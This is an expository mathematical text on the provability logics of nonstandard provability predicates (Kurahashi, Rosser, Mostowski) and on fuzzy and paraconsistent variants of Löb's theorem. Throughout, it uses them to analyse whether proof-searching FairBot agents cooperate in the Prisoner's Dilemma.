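Kurahashi (2022), in *The provability logic of all provability predicates*, proved that N contains exactly the laws shared by all provability predicates. Later papers found the logics of many narrower classes, and Kogure and Kurahashi (2025), in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements*, survey these logics and add four more. For each logic in the table, there is a single predicate that satisfies exactly its laws.

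| Logic | Class of provability predicates | Completeness proof |
|---|---|---|
| N | all | Kurahashi |
| N4 | those with D3 | Kurahashi |
| NR | all Rosser predicates | Kurahashi |
| NR4 | Rosser predicates with D3 | Kurahashi |
| NP, ND | those for which PA proves P, or every instance of D | Kogure and Kurahashi |
| NP4, ND4 | the same, with D3 | Kogure and Kurahashi |
| EN, ECN | those with E, or with E and C | Kogure |
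| ENP, END, ECNP | the same, with P or D added | Kogure |
| MN, MN4 | those with M, or with M and D3 | *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* |
| MNP, MND, MNP4 | the same, with P or D added | *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* |
| K | those with distribution | Kurahashi |
| KD | those with distribution and P | Kurahashi |
| GL | those with distribution and D3 | Solovay |

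Each of these logics except GL holds on the one-world frame of the previous section and so cannot define a Gödel sentence.

The proofs adapt Solovay's method of building models inside arithmetic. Kogure's proof for EN runs roughly as follows:

1. List the formulas that EN does not prove. For each one, take a finite neighbourhood model in which it fails at some world. Number the worlds of all these models 1, 2, 3 and so on.
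2. Write a program h that starts at 0 and searches through PA's theorems. If they imply "h never reaches world j", h moves to world j and stays there. (If there are several such worlds, it picks the one with the lowest number.)
3. In fact h never moves. If it reached j, PA could prove this by following the calculation, and PA would also have proved the opposite. It follows that PA cannot prove of any world that h never reaches it.
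4. Write a second program that lists PA's theorems while h stays at 0. If h moves to a world i, the program uses the neighbourhoods of i to decide what else to list. Let □A mean that this program lists A. Since h never moves, the program lists exactly the theorems.
5. Interpret each letter p as "h reaches a world where p is true". On the assumption that h reaches world i, PA can show that a formula's translation holds just when the formula is true at i. If PA proved the translation of a formula that fails at i, it could prove that h never reaches i, which step 3 rules out.

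Some modal logics are not the provability logic of any provability predicate. Kogure (2024), in *Arithmetical completeness for some extensions of the pure logic of necessitation*, lists four, including K4 and KT, which is K with the axiom □A→A. K4 is excluded because any provability predicate that satisfies distribution and axiom 4 also satisfies Löb's axiom, which K4 does not prove. KT is excluded because it becomes inconsistent when a Gödel sentence is added, as S4 does. The argument against KT uses neither distribution nor axiom 4, so an agent cannot gain full trust in its own proofs by giving them up.

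Kogure and Kurahashi's survey leaves EN4, ENP4 and ECN4 unsettled. Axiom 4 is hard to handle in neighbourhood models, but there may also be a deeper obstacle, since E and D3 might yield a further law through the diagonal lemma, just as distribution and D3 yield Löb's axiom. The survey also leaves open most logics that have C but not E. *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2026) proves completeness for several logics in this group with respect to modal models.

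### What the second incompleteness theorem needs

Without distribution, "PA cannot prove its own consistency" becomes several different theorems. The weakest consistency statement is ¬□⊥. Rule R is stronger, and the schema D, which has an instance ¬(□A∧□¬A) for each sentence A, is stronger still. The strongest is a single arithmetical sentence that asserts D for all formulas. With E, ¬□⊥ yields R, because every refutable sentence is equivalent to ⊥. With C, R yields D, because □A∧□¬A then implies □(A∧¬A), which R refutes.

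Kurahashi's work on refinements of the theorem shows which conditions rule out which statements:

| Conditions on the predicate | Consequence |
|---|---|
| E and D3 | PA does not prove every instance of D |
| C and D3 | rule R fails |
| E, C and D3 | PA does not prove ¬□⊥ |

The proofs for the first and last rows start from a Gödel sentence g. Since g is equivalent to ¬□g, E gives □g→□¬□g, and D3 gives □g→□□g. If PA proved every instance of D, it would prove ¬□g, and therefore g. By necessitation it would also prove □g, so it would be inconsistent. If C holds too, □g implies □(□g∧¬□g), which by E is equivalent to □⊥. A proof of ¬□⊥ is then enough to refute □g, and the rest of the argument is the same.

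The middle row needs a different sentence, because without E we cannot replace a formula inside the box with an equivalent one. Let f be a sentence equivalent to □¬(f∧□f). Then f∧□f implies □¬(f∧□f), □f and □□f, which C combines into the box of an explicit contradiction. PA refutes that boxed formula by rule R, so it proves ¬(f∧□f). By necessitation and the choice of f, PA also proves f, and then □f, which together contradict ¬(f∧□f).

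All three conditions in the last row are necessary for that result, because PA proves ¬□⊥ for some predicates that satisfy only two of them. Mostowski's predicate satisfies C and D3, some Rosser predicates satisfy E and D3, and others satisfy E and C.

### E, C and D3 do not give Löb's rule

E, C and D3 give the second incompleteness theorem but not Löb's rule, even though the second incompleteness theorem is usually a special case of Löb's theorem. The counterexample is a predicate that Kurahashi built to show that the three conditions are weaker than distribution and D3.

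The construction starts from a sentence ξ that PA does not prove equivalent to any Σ₁ sentence. A Σ₁ sentence has the form "some number has property P", where P can be checked mechanically. For each number m, let X_m be a finite set of formulas with codes below m. It starts with the formulas that have proofs up to m. One then adds conjunctions of members, □A for each member A, and any formula that proofs up to m show to be equivalent to a member, always keeping to codes below m. The formula □A is defined to mean that A belongs to some X_m that does not contain ξ. This definition refers to itself, which the recursion theorem allows.

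Every formula that enters one of these sets is equivalent to a Σ₁ sentence, so ξ never enters any of them. The predicate is therefore true of exactly the theorems, and the three ways of adding formulas ensure that it satisfies E, C and D3.

By definition, however, □ξ would require a set that both contains ξ and does not contain it. PA therefore refutes □ξ and so proves □ξ→ξ. But PA does not prove ξ, because every theorem is equivalent to 0=0, which is a Σ₁ sentence. Löb's rule fails for ξ, as it does for p in the second two-world frame. M fails too, since it would give □⊥→□ξ and hence ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove for this predicate.

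This does not show that two FairBots using the predicate would defect. PA does not refute ξ either, since ξ would then be equivalent to the Σ₁ sentence 0=1. So ξ is not equivalent to □ξ, which means it is not a Henkin sentence. The example leaves open whether E, C and D3 allow an unprovable Henkin sentence.

Kurahashi also uses the three conditions to prove a weaker form of Löb's theorem, which says that if PA proves □(A∧□B)→A for every sentence B, then PA proves A. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to □L→A. By D3 and C, □L implies □(L∧□L). Since L∧□L is equivalent to A∧□L, E gives □(A∧□L), and the assumption then gives A. So PA proves □L→A, which is equivalent to L. It therefore proves L, then □L, and then A.

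We can use this result to design a FairBot that does not need M. It cooperates when there is a proof of any conjunction whose first part is "my opponent cooperates with me". If c is the statement that it cooperates with its copy, PA proves □(c∧□B)→c for every B, directly from the definition. By the weaker theorem, PA proves c, so both copies cooperate. The change does not make the agent easier to exploit, because if a sound theory proves a conjunction, the first part is true.

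### Rosser provability

Rosser's predicate, which holds of A when A has a proof and no proof of ¬A comes earlier, always satisfies rule R. Suppose PA refutes A, and let n be the code of a proof of ¬A. PA proves, case by case, that no number up to n codes a proof of A. It follows in PA that any proof of A would come after a proof of ¬A, so PA proves that A is not Rosser-provable. Taking A to be ⊥ gives ¬□⊥.

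The laws a Rosser predicate satisfies depend on the order in which proofs are listed. David Guaspari and Solovay found Rosser predicates with neither distribution nor D3. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* constructs three that have one or the other, and compares which consistency statements PA proves for them. The "instance law" in the table is □∀xA(x) → ∀x□A(x), meaning that if a general statement is provable, so is each instance.

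| Laws of the Rosser predicate | ¬□⊥ | every instance of D | D as a single sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| distribution | proved | proved | proved |
| distribution and the instance law | proved | proved | not proved |
| M, D3 and the instance law | proved | not proved | not proved |

The first predicate gets distribution by rearranging proofs. A program lists PA's theorems in the usual order and checks at each stage whether some assignment of truth values makes all the theorems so far true (and meets some other conditions). If the check fails, the program takes the last assignment that worked and lists all formulas, putting each formula that is true under that assignment before its negation. A formula is then Rosser-provable exactly when it is true under the assignment, and truth under an assignment is closed under modus ponens. The check never fails, because PA is consistent. But PA cannot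 prove this, so a proof of distribution in PA must also cover the case where the check fails, and the rearrangement ensures that distribution holds there too.

Löb's theorem fails for all three predicates, but its proof fails at different lines. With distribution, the proof fails at line 9, □L→□□L. With M and D3, line 5 is still valid because M is enough to derive □L→□(□L→A), but the proof fails at line 6, which has to combine □(□L→A) with □□L.

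### FairBot with a Rosser search

Because ⊤ and ⊥ are both Henkin sentences for a Rosser predicate, the equations for two FairBots have mutual cooperation and mutual defection as solutions. To find out what decides between them, we need ordinary provability alongside Rosser's. Let □ be the ordinary predicate again, and write ■ for Rosser's, as Vladimir Shavrukov did in a logic that covers both. Kurahashi lists its axioms, which include these two:

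- ■A → □A
- □A → (□⊥ ∨ ■A)

If PA is consistent, the two predicates agree. Let h be a Henkin sentence for ■, so that PA proves h ↔ ■h. We can tell what PA proves about h in two cases.

Suppose first that PA proves □⊥→h. By the second axiom, □h implies □⊥ or ■h, and each of these implies h. So PA proves □h→h, and by the ordinary form of Löb's theorem it proves h.

Suppose instead that PA proves □⊥→¬h. Then h implies ¬□⊥, so □h implies □¬□⊥, which implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom. But h implies ■h and therefore □h, so h implies □⊥ and hence ¬h. So PA refutes h.

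A Rosser Henkin sentence is thus provable, refutable or independent in PA exactly when it is in PA with the extra axiom □⊥. If PA were inconsistent, every sentence would have a proof, and ■h would mean that a proof of h comes before any proof of ¬h. So two copies of a Rosser FairBot cooperate only if PA can prove that, if PA is inconsistent, a proof that they cooperate comes before any proof that they defect. Otherwise neither finds the proof it needs, and both defect. The outcome depends on how the programmer has ordered proofs for the case where PA is inconsistent, which never arises. With the first of the three predicates above, it can depend on which truth assignment has the smallest code number.

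The independent case occurs for some proof orders and not for others. One can also fix the sentence and look for a suitable order. *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (2021) cites a result of this kind, about when a given sentence is a Henkin sentence for some Rosser predicate.

The construction of the self-reference matters as well as the choice of predicate, as Henkin's example Prov\* showed. Mostowski's predicate also excludes a single contradiction, 0≠0, and Löb's theorem fails for it too. But for every other sentence, PA proves that the predicate agrees with ordinary provability, so by Löb's theorem for ordinary provability, all Henkin sentences other than 0≠0 are provable. Two copies of FairBot that use this predicate therefore cooperate, unless the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy is literally 0≠0.

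Rosser agents also have the advantage that PA can prove when they defect. The ordinary FairBot's move against DefectBot is □⊥, which PA cannot refute, so PrudentBot needs the stronger theory PA+1. A Rosser FairBot's move is ■⊥, which PA does refute. A PrudentBot that makes Rosser searches can therefore do both of its searches in PA. PA also proves that this PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, while proving this for the ordinary version requires PA+2. But against a Rosser FairBot the equations reduce to a ↔ ■b and b ↔ ■a, so this PrudentBot has the same two possible outcomes as FairBot.

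### Do these predicates still express provability?

Henkin's objection to Kreisel, that such a predicate expresses a different proposition, also applies to Rosser's predicate. PA can prove ¬■⊥ even for an inconsistent theory, by the same finite check as before, if the theory's first proof of ¬⊥ comes before its first proof of ⊥. So ¬■⊥ is a poor way to express consistency. On this view, Löb's conditions are part of what it means to express provability, and Rosser predicates are technical tools that show what happens without them.

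The opposing view is that consistency is part of the notion of proof, so a provability predicate for which PA cannot prove ¬□⊥ leaves something out. *Visibilism and Visibility Theory* (Bjørdal 2026) takes Rosser-style provability and the logic KD as the starting point for a provability theory. Bjørdal's own axioms include distribution and a form of D.

For agents that run as programs, the code partly determines which provability predicate describes them. The ordinary predicate describes a program that only searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and describing that program with Rosser's predicate instead does not change its behaviour. If the program also checks for an earlier proof of the opposite, Rosser's predicate describes it correctly. The extra check never finds anything as long as the theory is consistent, but it changes what PA can prove about the program, so it can change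 whether two copies cooperate.

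## Many-valued logics: when provability and truth come in degrees

In all the models so far, a sentence is either true or false at each world. Fuzzy logics give it a value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They could describe agents whose guarantees are good but not perfect, such as one that cooperates if it finds a proof and its hardware is working. On frames without loops or endless paths, self-referential equations still have exactly one solution. But in one of the two main fuzzy logics, Löb's axiom fails, and small imperfections can add up until no cooperation is left.

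### Łukasiewicz logic and Gödel logic

The two logics differ in how they calculate the value of a compound sentence from the values a and b of its parts:

| | Łukasiewicz logic | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | max(0, a+b−1) | min(a, b) |
| A → B | min(1, 1−a+b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| ¬A | 1−a | 1 if a = 0, otherwise 0 |

In both, A→B has value 1 exactly when a ≤ b, so A↔B has value 1 exactly when A and B have the same value. A sentence holds only if its value is 1. (The paraconsistent logic LP, discussed later, also counts a middle value as holding.)

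Łukasiewicz logic has a second conjunction, which takes the minimum, so the one in the table is called strong conjunction and written ⊙. Using a premise twice with ⊙ can lower the value. If A has value 0.8, A⊙A has value 0.6, whereas in Gödel logic "A and A" has the same value as A. Contraction therefore fails in Łukasiewicz logic and holds in Gödel logic.

Hansoul and Teheux's *Completeness results for many-valued Łukasiewicz modal systems and relational semantics* defines the value of □A at a world as the least value that A has at the accessible worlds, or the greatest lower bound of those values if there are infinitely many such worlds. At an end world, □A has value 1. Distribution and necessitation hold under this definition, and so does axiom 4 if the frame is transitive.

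Distribution can fail if accessibility also comes in degrees. *On Łukasiewicz Topological Semantics* (Khan, Martins and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two worlds. World w has full access to itself and access to v to degree ½, and the value of □A at w is now the least value of "degree of access → A" across the two worlds. At w, p and q both have value 1, while at v, p has value ½ and q has value 0. Then □(p→q) and □p both have value 1 at w, but □q has value ½, so the distribution axiom has value ½. The degree of access counts once in each of the two premises but only once in the conclusion. In Gödel logic this makes no difference, and *Bi-modal Gödel logic over [0,1]-valued Kripke frames* (2011) proves that distribution is valid there even with degrees of access. From here on, we assume accessibility is all or nothing.

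### One solution, but not always a formula

In GL we solved modalised equations by working outwards from the end worlds. On frames without endless paths, this recursion works for any truth tables, as long as a biconditional holds only between equal values. Every modalised equation therefore has exactly one solution on these frames in Łukasiewicz logic, Gödel logic and any other logic that meets this condition.

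But the argument doesn't show that a formula expresses the solution. A good test is Löb's own sentence L, with L ↔ (□L→q). In GL the solution is □q→q. Suppose that q has the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on a chain of three worlds:

| Rank | q | L in Łukasiewicz logic | □q→q in Łukasiewicz logic | L and □q→q in Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
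| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

GL's solution is wrong in Łukasiewicz logic from rank 2 on, and no other formula can replace it. If the values of L keep falling slowly and stay above ½, then L(n) = 1 − L(n−1) + q(n), where n is the rank. A small change in q at any of the n+1 ranks up to n therefore changes L at rank n. Suppose a formula with m occurrences of q expressed L at every rank. The value of a box comes from a single world, the one where the formula inside is lowest, so each occurrence of q contributes its value at one world only. (If several worlds tie, we can break the tie with a small change to q.) There are therefore at most m worlds where a small change in q changes the formula's value. At rank m, there are m+1 such worlds for L, so the formula doesn't express L.

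Łukasiewicz logic thus lacks the fixed-point property even on the frames of GL, but Gödel logic has it. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (Litak 2017) surveys fixed-point theorems for versions of GL based on intuitionistic logic, which has no law of excluded middle. Gödel logic is intuitionistic logic with the extra axiom (A→B)∨(B→A), and Löb's axiom is valid in it on the frames of GL, as shown below, so the usual fixed points still work.

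Łukasiewicz logic with finitely many values regains definable solutions if it has a name for each value. Let the values be 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. For each k, the logic has a two-valued formula that means "A has value at least k/n", and □A has value at least k/n exactly when A does at every accessible world. We can therefore replace p with n two-valued letters, one for each k from 1 to n, which turns the equation into a system of n modalised equations in GL. This system has a solution in GL, and we can use the names of the values to combine its n parts into a solution for p. So L can't be defined because there is a continuum of values, which makes it possible for the value of L to encode more and more information as the ranks go up.

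### How Löb's axiom loses value

Take three worlds u, v and w, where w has access to v and u, and v has access to u. Let p be 0.8 at u and 0.6 at v. In Łukasiewicz logic we get:

| World | p | □p | □p→p |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| v | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At w, □(□p→p) is therefore 0.8 and □p is 0.6, so Löb's axiom □(□p→p)→□p has value 0.8. Longer chains lower this value further. With five worlds below w and p falling by 0.2 at each, from 0.8 to 0, □(□p→p) is still 0.8 but □p is 0, so the axiom has value 0.2. With k worlds and p falling by 1/k at each, the axiom has value 1/k, which approaches 0 as k grows.

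The premise □p→p has a value slightly below 1 at each world, and the argument from the end world up to w uses it once per world. The axiom, however, includes it only once. If we instead put five copies of □(□p→p), joined by ⊙, on the left of the conditional in the five-world example, their combined value is 0, so the conditional has value 1.

For the infinite-valued logic, no fixed number of copies of a premise is enough for every chain. With n+1 values, n copies always suffice, because n copies of a premise with value below 1 have the combined value 0. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, states the corresponding fact about contraction, that n uses of a premise can replace n+1 in the (n+1)-valued logic. The n-fold conjunction pⁿ has value 1 if p does and 0 otherwise, so it means "p is fully true". Teheux (2015), in *Modal definability based on Łukasiewicz validity relations*,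 proves that replacing every letter p with pⁿ makes a formula valid on exactly the frames where the original is classically valid. Löb's axiom therefore holds for the sentence "p is fully true", even though it fails for p.

In Gödel logic, the axiom always has value 1 on these frames. Let c be the value of □(□p→p) at w. Then □p→p is at least c at every world v accessible from w. If p is at least c at every world accessible from v, then □p is at least c at v. Either □p→p has the same value as p at v, or p is at least as high as □p there. In both cases, p is at least c at v. Working back from the end worlds, p is at least c at every world accessible from w, so □p is at least c at w. With the values in the table above, □p→p drops to 0.6 at v, so □(□p→p) and □p are both 0.6 at w.

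### FairBots with exact and partial guarantees

Löb's rule holds in both logics on these frames. If □A→A has value 1 at every world, then A has value 1 at the end worlds, because □A has value 1 there, and then, working backwards, at every other world. This argument applies to each model separately, so it still works when we add agents' definitions as axioms, unlike the weak form of the rule in K. So for two ordinary FairBots, defined by a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, both a and b have value 1 at every world, and the FairBots cooperate.

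Litak reports Aldo Ursini's theorem that adding Löb's rule to intuitionistic K4 has the same effect as adding Löb's axiom. This equivalence fails in Łukasiewicz logic, as it did in the system S\*, which also lacks contraction.

Now suppose each FairBot also needs its hardware to work, and that "the hardware works", r, has value 0.99 at every world. The equations become a ↔ □b⊙r and b ↔ □a⊙r. At rank 0 both agents have the value 0.99. Since each rank takes over the value of the one before and loses another 0.01, they reach 0 at rank 99. In Gödel logic, where the conjunction is the minimum, they stay at 0.99. Product logic, a third fuzzy logic that Khan and colleagues mention, multiplies the values of the two parts, so there the agents decline more slowly:

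| Rank | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 99 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

If we read the agents' actual moves off the high ranks, as in GL, both agents defect in Łukasiewicz logic even though each is 99% of a FairBot. The Łukasiewicz column is right if flaws accumulate from one step to the next. Gödel logic is the better description if 0.99 is the quality of the system's worst component, because relying on that component again doesn't make things worse.

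### Worlds with access to themselves

On the one-world frame of the earlier test, □p always has the same value as p. Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p therefore becomes p = 1−p in Łukasiewicz logic and gains the solution ½. Henkin's equation p ↔ □p becomes p = p, so every value from 0 to 1 is a solution. In Gödel logic, Gödel's equation still has no solution, because ¬p is 0 when p is positive and 1 when p is 0.

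In Łukasiewicz logic, fixed-point equations always have a solution on a finite frame because the connectives are continuous, meaning that a small change in the parts never makes the value of the whole jump. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay defending a theory of truth based on this logic, explains this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. With one unknown, the graph of a continuous function from [0,1] to [0,1] must meet the diagonal. The theorem also covers any finite number of unknowns, and p need not be modalised. The earlier pair of agents, one copying its opponent's move and the other doing the opposite, now has a solution, with both at ½.

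Finitely many values are not enough for this. If A⊕B adds the values of A and B up to a maximum of 1, then p ↔ ¬(□p⊕□p) requires p = ⅓, but three-valued logic has only the values 0, ½ and 1. More generally, if the values are multiples of 1/n, the same equation with n copies of □p requires p = 1/(n+1), which is not one of them. So each finite-valued Łukasiewicz logic has an equation without a solution on this frame.

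Although ½ is a solution, no formula of Łukasiewicz logic is equivalent to it on this frame, because every formula has value 0 or 1 when all its letters do. A logic whose theorems hold on the frame can express its Gödel sentence only if it has a constant for ½.

### From a degree to a move

An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma must either cooperate or defect, but the value ½ corresponds to neither action. It also isn't obvious what such values mean. Łukasiewicz introduced a third value for statements about an open future, and Smith (2010), in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field*, argues that it marks the lack of a truth value more than a value between true and false. On that reading, it makes little sense to add further values. *Infinitesimally False* instead suggests applying them to vague statements such as "that box is small", where A→B is fully true when B is at least as true as A.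 In Gödel logic, according to *Towards a Proof Theory of Gödel Modal Logics* (2011), only the order of the values matters, and on ordinary frames one can raise every value above a given threshold to 1 and leave the lower values unchanged.

To turn a value into a move, the programmer has to set a threshold, such as having the agent cooperate if the value is at least 0.9. If the agent solves its equation before applying the threshold, its sentence p may have the value ½ while the agent defects. Then p no longer describes what the agent does, and an opponent who reasons about p is not reasoning about the agent's actual move.

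The alternative is to put the threshold into the equation. Let T(A) be 1 if A has value at least 0.9, and 0 otherwise. On the one-world frame, p ↔ ¬T(□p) has no solution, since p would have to be 0 if it is at least 0.9 and 1 if it is lower. The equation p ↔ T(□p) has exactly two solutions, 0 and 1. The threshold therefore brings back the original problems of missing and non-unique solutions. T is not continuous, which is why the first equation can lack a solution and why infinite-valued Łukasiewicz logic cannot define T.

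We could replace T with a steep but continuous function, such as one that rises from 0 at 0.85 to 1 at 0.95. Then p ↔ ¬T(□p) has a solution at about 0.86, in the narrow range where the function's value is strictly between 0 and 1. Making the function steeper narrows this range, but the solution stays inside it.

Thresholds are harmless on frames without loops or endless paths, because the recursion argument doesn't require continuity. They can also keep the losses in the hardware example from accumulating. With a ↔ T(□b⊙r) and b ↔ T(□a⊙r), both agents have the value 1 at rank 0, so the next rank starts again from 1 and the loss of 0.01 is never carried forward. If the agents apply the threshold only at the end, their value is already below 0.9 at rank 10.

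### Arithmetic with a truth predicate

These models don't yet cover agents that reason in arithmetic, where the intermediate values disappear. In *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, Restall (1995) proves that Peano arithmetic has the same theorems in this logic as in classical logic. The proof first shows by induction that every number either is or is not 0, because 0 = 0 and no successor is 0. It then shows that for any y and z, some number x equals 0 to exactly the degree that y equals z. Since "x = 0" is two-valued, so is "y = z", and so are all sentences built from such equations. The provability predicate is also built from them, so it is two-valued too, and two FairBots that use this arithmetic cooperate as usual.

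Degrees of truth can enter only through new vocabulary. The obvious candidate is a truth predicate Tr with the axiom A ↔ Tr(⌜A⌝) for every sentence A. It behaves like the box on the one-world frame. In classical logic, the predicate leads to a contradiction through the liar sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is not true, but in Łukasiewicz logic this sentence can have the value ½. Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson proved in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic* (2000) that the resulting theory is consistent, as long as induction applies only to arithmetical formulas.

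Restall showed that the theory is nevertheless ω-inconsistent, which is a serious defect. It proves that some number has a certain property while refuting the property for 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Infinitesimally False* explains this with a sentence R that is equivalent to "for some n, the conjunction of n copies of R is false", where the conjunction is ⊙. If R has value 1, all these conjunctions also have value 1, so R should have value 0. If R has value 1−ε for some ε > 0, the conjunction of n copies has value 0 once n is at least 1/ε, so R should have value 1. No value works for R if n ranges over the ordinary natural numbers.

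Bacon derives the same result without truth values and traces it to one principle about quantifiers. If A implies that something is F, the principle lets us infer that there is something that A implies is F. Bacon describes two weaker logics without this principle but doesn't prove that either can support a truth predicate over the standard numbers. *Infinitesimally False* instead proposes adding values infinitely close to 1, so that R can have one of them, but notes that its treatment of quantifiers may leave a theory with fewer numbers than Peano arithmetic.

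ω-inconsistency sounds fatal for agents that rely on proofs, but FairBot survives it. Any proof uses only finitely many of the axioms for Tr. By Brouwer's theorem, we can satisfy any finite number of them over the ordinary natural numbers, since quantifiers in Łukasiewicz logic preserve continuity here. So every arithmetical sentence that the theory proves is true. If the opponents' moves are arithmetical sentences, FairBot never cooperates with one that defects. Löb's theorem holds as well, even for sentences that contain Tr, because its proof needs contraction only for sentences of the form □L, and these are two-valued. Two FairBots that search for proofs in this theory therefore cooperate.

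This would not work with a stronger theory of truth. Smith reports that Hájek and colleagues also proved that the theory becomes inconsistent if both induction covers formulas with Tr and the truth predicate commutes with the connectives, so that, for example, ¬A is true to the degree that A is untrue. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so FairBot would cooperate even with DefectBot.

### Degrees of truth and probabilities

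Fuzzy truth values and probabilities follow different rules, so a truth value of 0.99 is not a probability of 0.99. In a fuzzy logic, the values of the parts determine the value of the whole, but Hájek (2006) points out that probability doesn't work this way. On a single toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" both have probability ½. "Heads and heads" also has probability ½, but "heads and tails" has probability 0. No truth table can give both results, because the inputs are ½ and ½ in each case.

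Łukasiewicz conjunction still gives a lower bound on probability. If A has probability a and B has probability b, the probability that both are true is at least max(0, a+b−1), which is the value of A⊙B. So if each step in the hardware example has a 1% chance of failure, the Łukasiewicz column also gives the minimum probability that no step has failed. The true probability may be much higher, for instance if the same rare fault causes all the failures.

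Probabilities also handle sharp thresholds better than degrees of truth do. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about an approach of Paul Christiano's, considers the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the probability is 30% or more, the sentence is false, and if it is lower, the sentence is true. If the probability is replaced by a degree of truth, the resulting threshold equation has no solution. In Christiano's approach, the agent assigns the sentence almost exactly 30% and remains uncertain whether the exact figure is slightly below or slightly above. The sentence is still either true or false, but this uncertainty allows its probability to be 30%.

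The general principle is that if the agent's probability for A lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. A fixed-point theorem shows that an assignment of probabilities satisfying this principle exists, but not how to compute it. Löb's theorem makes it difficult for AI systems to trust successors that reason as they do. The post presents this approach as a possible way to establish that trust, and leaves open whether it works.

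The principle alone doesn't determine an agent's choice. A comment on the post describes an agent that can take 5 for certain or choose an option that pays 10 with 90% probability and nothing otherwise. The agent can satisfy all the requirements and still take the 5, although the other option is worth 9 on average. Because the agent is certain it won't choose that option, the principle hardly restricts its beliefs about what would happen if it did.

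## Paraconsistent logics: when modus ponens or consistency goes

In classical logic and in the fuzzy logics above, a FairBot whose theory is inconsistent cooperates even with DefectBot, because a contradiction entails everything (the principle of explosion). Paraconsistent logics reject explosion. Tedder (2014), in *Paraconsistent Logic for Dialethic Arithmetics*, distinguishes an inconsistent theory, which proves some sentence and its negation, from a trivial one, which proves every sentence. A paraconsistent theory can be inconsistent without being trivial, so an agent that uses one might still be able to tell who will cooperate with it. Using such a logic doesn't require believing a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* distinguishes paraconsistency, a property of a logic's consequence relation, from dialetheism, the view that some contradictions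 are true.

A classical proof of explosion has two steps. From A we get A∨B, and from A∨B and ¬A we get B. Paraconsistent logics usually reject the second step, the disjunctive syllogism. But in classical logic "if A, then B" means ¬A∨B, written A⊃B in this section, so modus ponens for ⊃ is a form of the disjunctive syllogism and fails with it. Relevant logics add a second conditional, →, that obeys modus ponens. Priest's logic LP (short for "logic of paradox") has only ⊃ and gives up modus ponens.

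### Relevant arithmetic

The best-known relevant logic, R, has modus ponens, transitivity, permutation and contraction for →, so it allows all the propositional steps in Löb's proof. In the 1970s Robert Meyer added Peano's axioms to R to obtain an arithmetic called R#. Ferguson and Priest (2021), in *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic*, explain its two conditionals with an example of Meyer's. The sentence 0=2 ⊃ 0=1 is a theorem because 0=2 is false. But 0=2 → 0=1 should not be a theorem, because 0 equals 2 but not 1 in arithmetic modulo 2.

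Arithmetic modulo 2 also yields a simple proof that R# is not trivial. Meyer's *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##* uses three values, in ascending order "false", "both" and "true". A sentence holds if its value is "both" or "true", and A→B holds exactly when the value of A is no higher than that of B. The model's only numbers are 0 and 1. The equations 0=0 and 1=1 have the value "both", because numbers that are equal modulo 2, such as 0 and 2, can still be different numbers. The equation 0=1 has the value "false". Every theorem of R# holds in this model, so R# does not prove 0=1. Meyer and Mortensen's *Inconsistent Models for Relevant Arithmetics* develops this method further.

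In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, a long-unpublished monograph from 1976, Meyer (2021) argues that this proof "repeals" Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because R# can formalise the proof and so prove a statement of its own consistency. Meyer accepts the theorem as a technical result about PA but denies that it has the significance logicians usually give it. In *Relevant Arithmetic and Mathematical Pluralism*, Weber (2021) concludes that relevant arithmetic probably doesn't describe how mathematicians have reasoned, though it may suggest how they could reason in future.

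In PA, three statements of consistency are equivalent because of explosion: "0=1 is unprovable", "0≠0 is unprovable" and "no sentence is provable together with its negation". They are not equivalent in R#. Calculating modulo larger numbers shows that R# proves no incorrect equation, but these models can't show that 0≠0 is unprovable, since they assign the value "both" to 0=0 and to its negation. To show that, Meyer needed a non-constructive argument about R##, a stronger system with an infinitary rule.

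This fits well with Löb's theorem. R# proves 0=0→(A→A) for every sentence A, by induction on the structure of A. Permutation and contraposition turn this into ¬A→(A→0≠0), and the converse also holds, so ¬A is equivalent to A→0≠0. The statement that 0≠0 is unprovable is therefore equivalent to

□(0≠0) → 0≠0,

which has the form □A→A. If Löb's theorem holds in R#, R# can prove this only by proving 0≠0. But the statement that 0=1 is unprovable is equivalent to □(0=1) → 0≠0, which has different sentences on its two sides, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. R# could therefore satisfy Löb's theorem and still prove the kind of consistency Meyer had in mind.

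Whether R# satisfies the theorem depends on the other items on the checklist. The sentence L has to be equivalent to □L→A, with the equivalence expressed using →, and R# has to prove distribution and axiom 4 for the same →. Axiom 4 is the hardest to check, because its usual proof in PA relies heavily on induction, and Meyer (1976), in *Relevant Arithmetic*, notes that some forms of induction are not relevantly valid. If all the conditions hold, two FairBots that search for proofs in R# cooperate.

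R# is also weaker than Meyer had hoped. Ferguson and Priest report that Harvey Friedman found a theorem of PA about quadratic residues that R# does not prove. The negation-free part of R# also holds for the complex numbers, where the theorem is false. R# is therefore not closed under the disjunctive syllogism, so it may contain both A and A⊃B without containing B. An agent that uses R# can miss proofs that an agent using PA would find. Meyer recovers part of the loss with translations that turn every theorem of PA into a theorem of R#.

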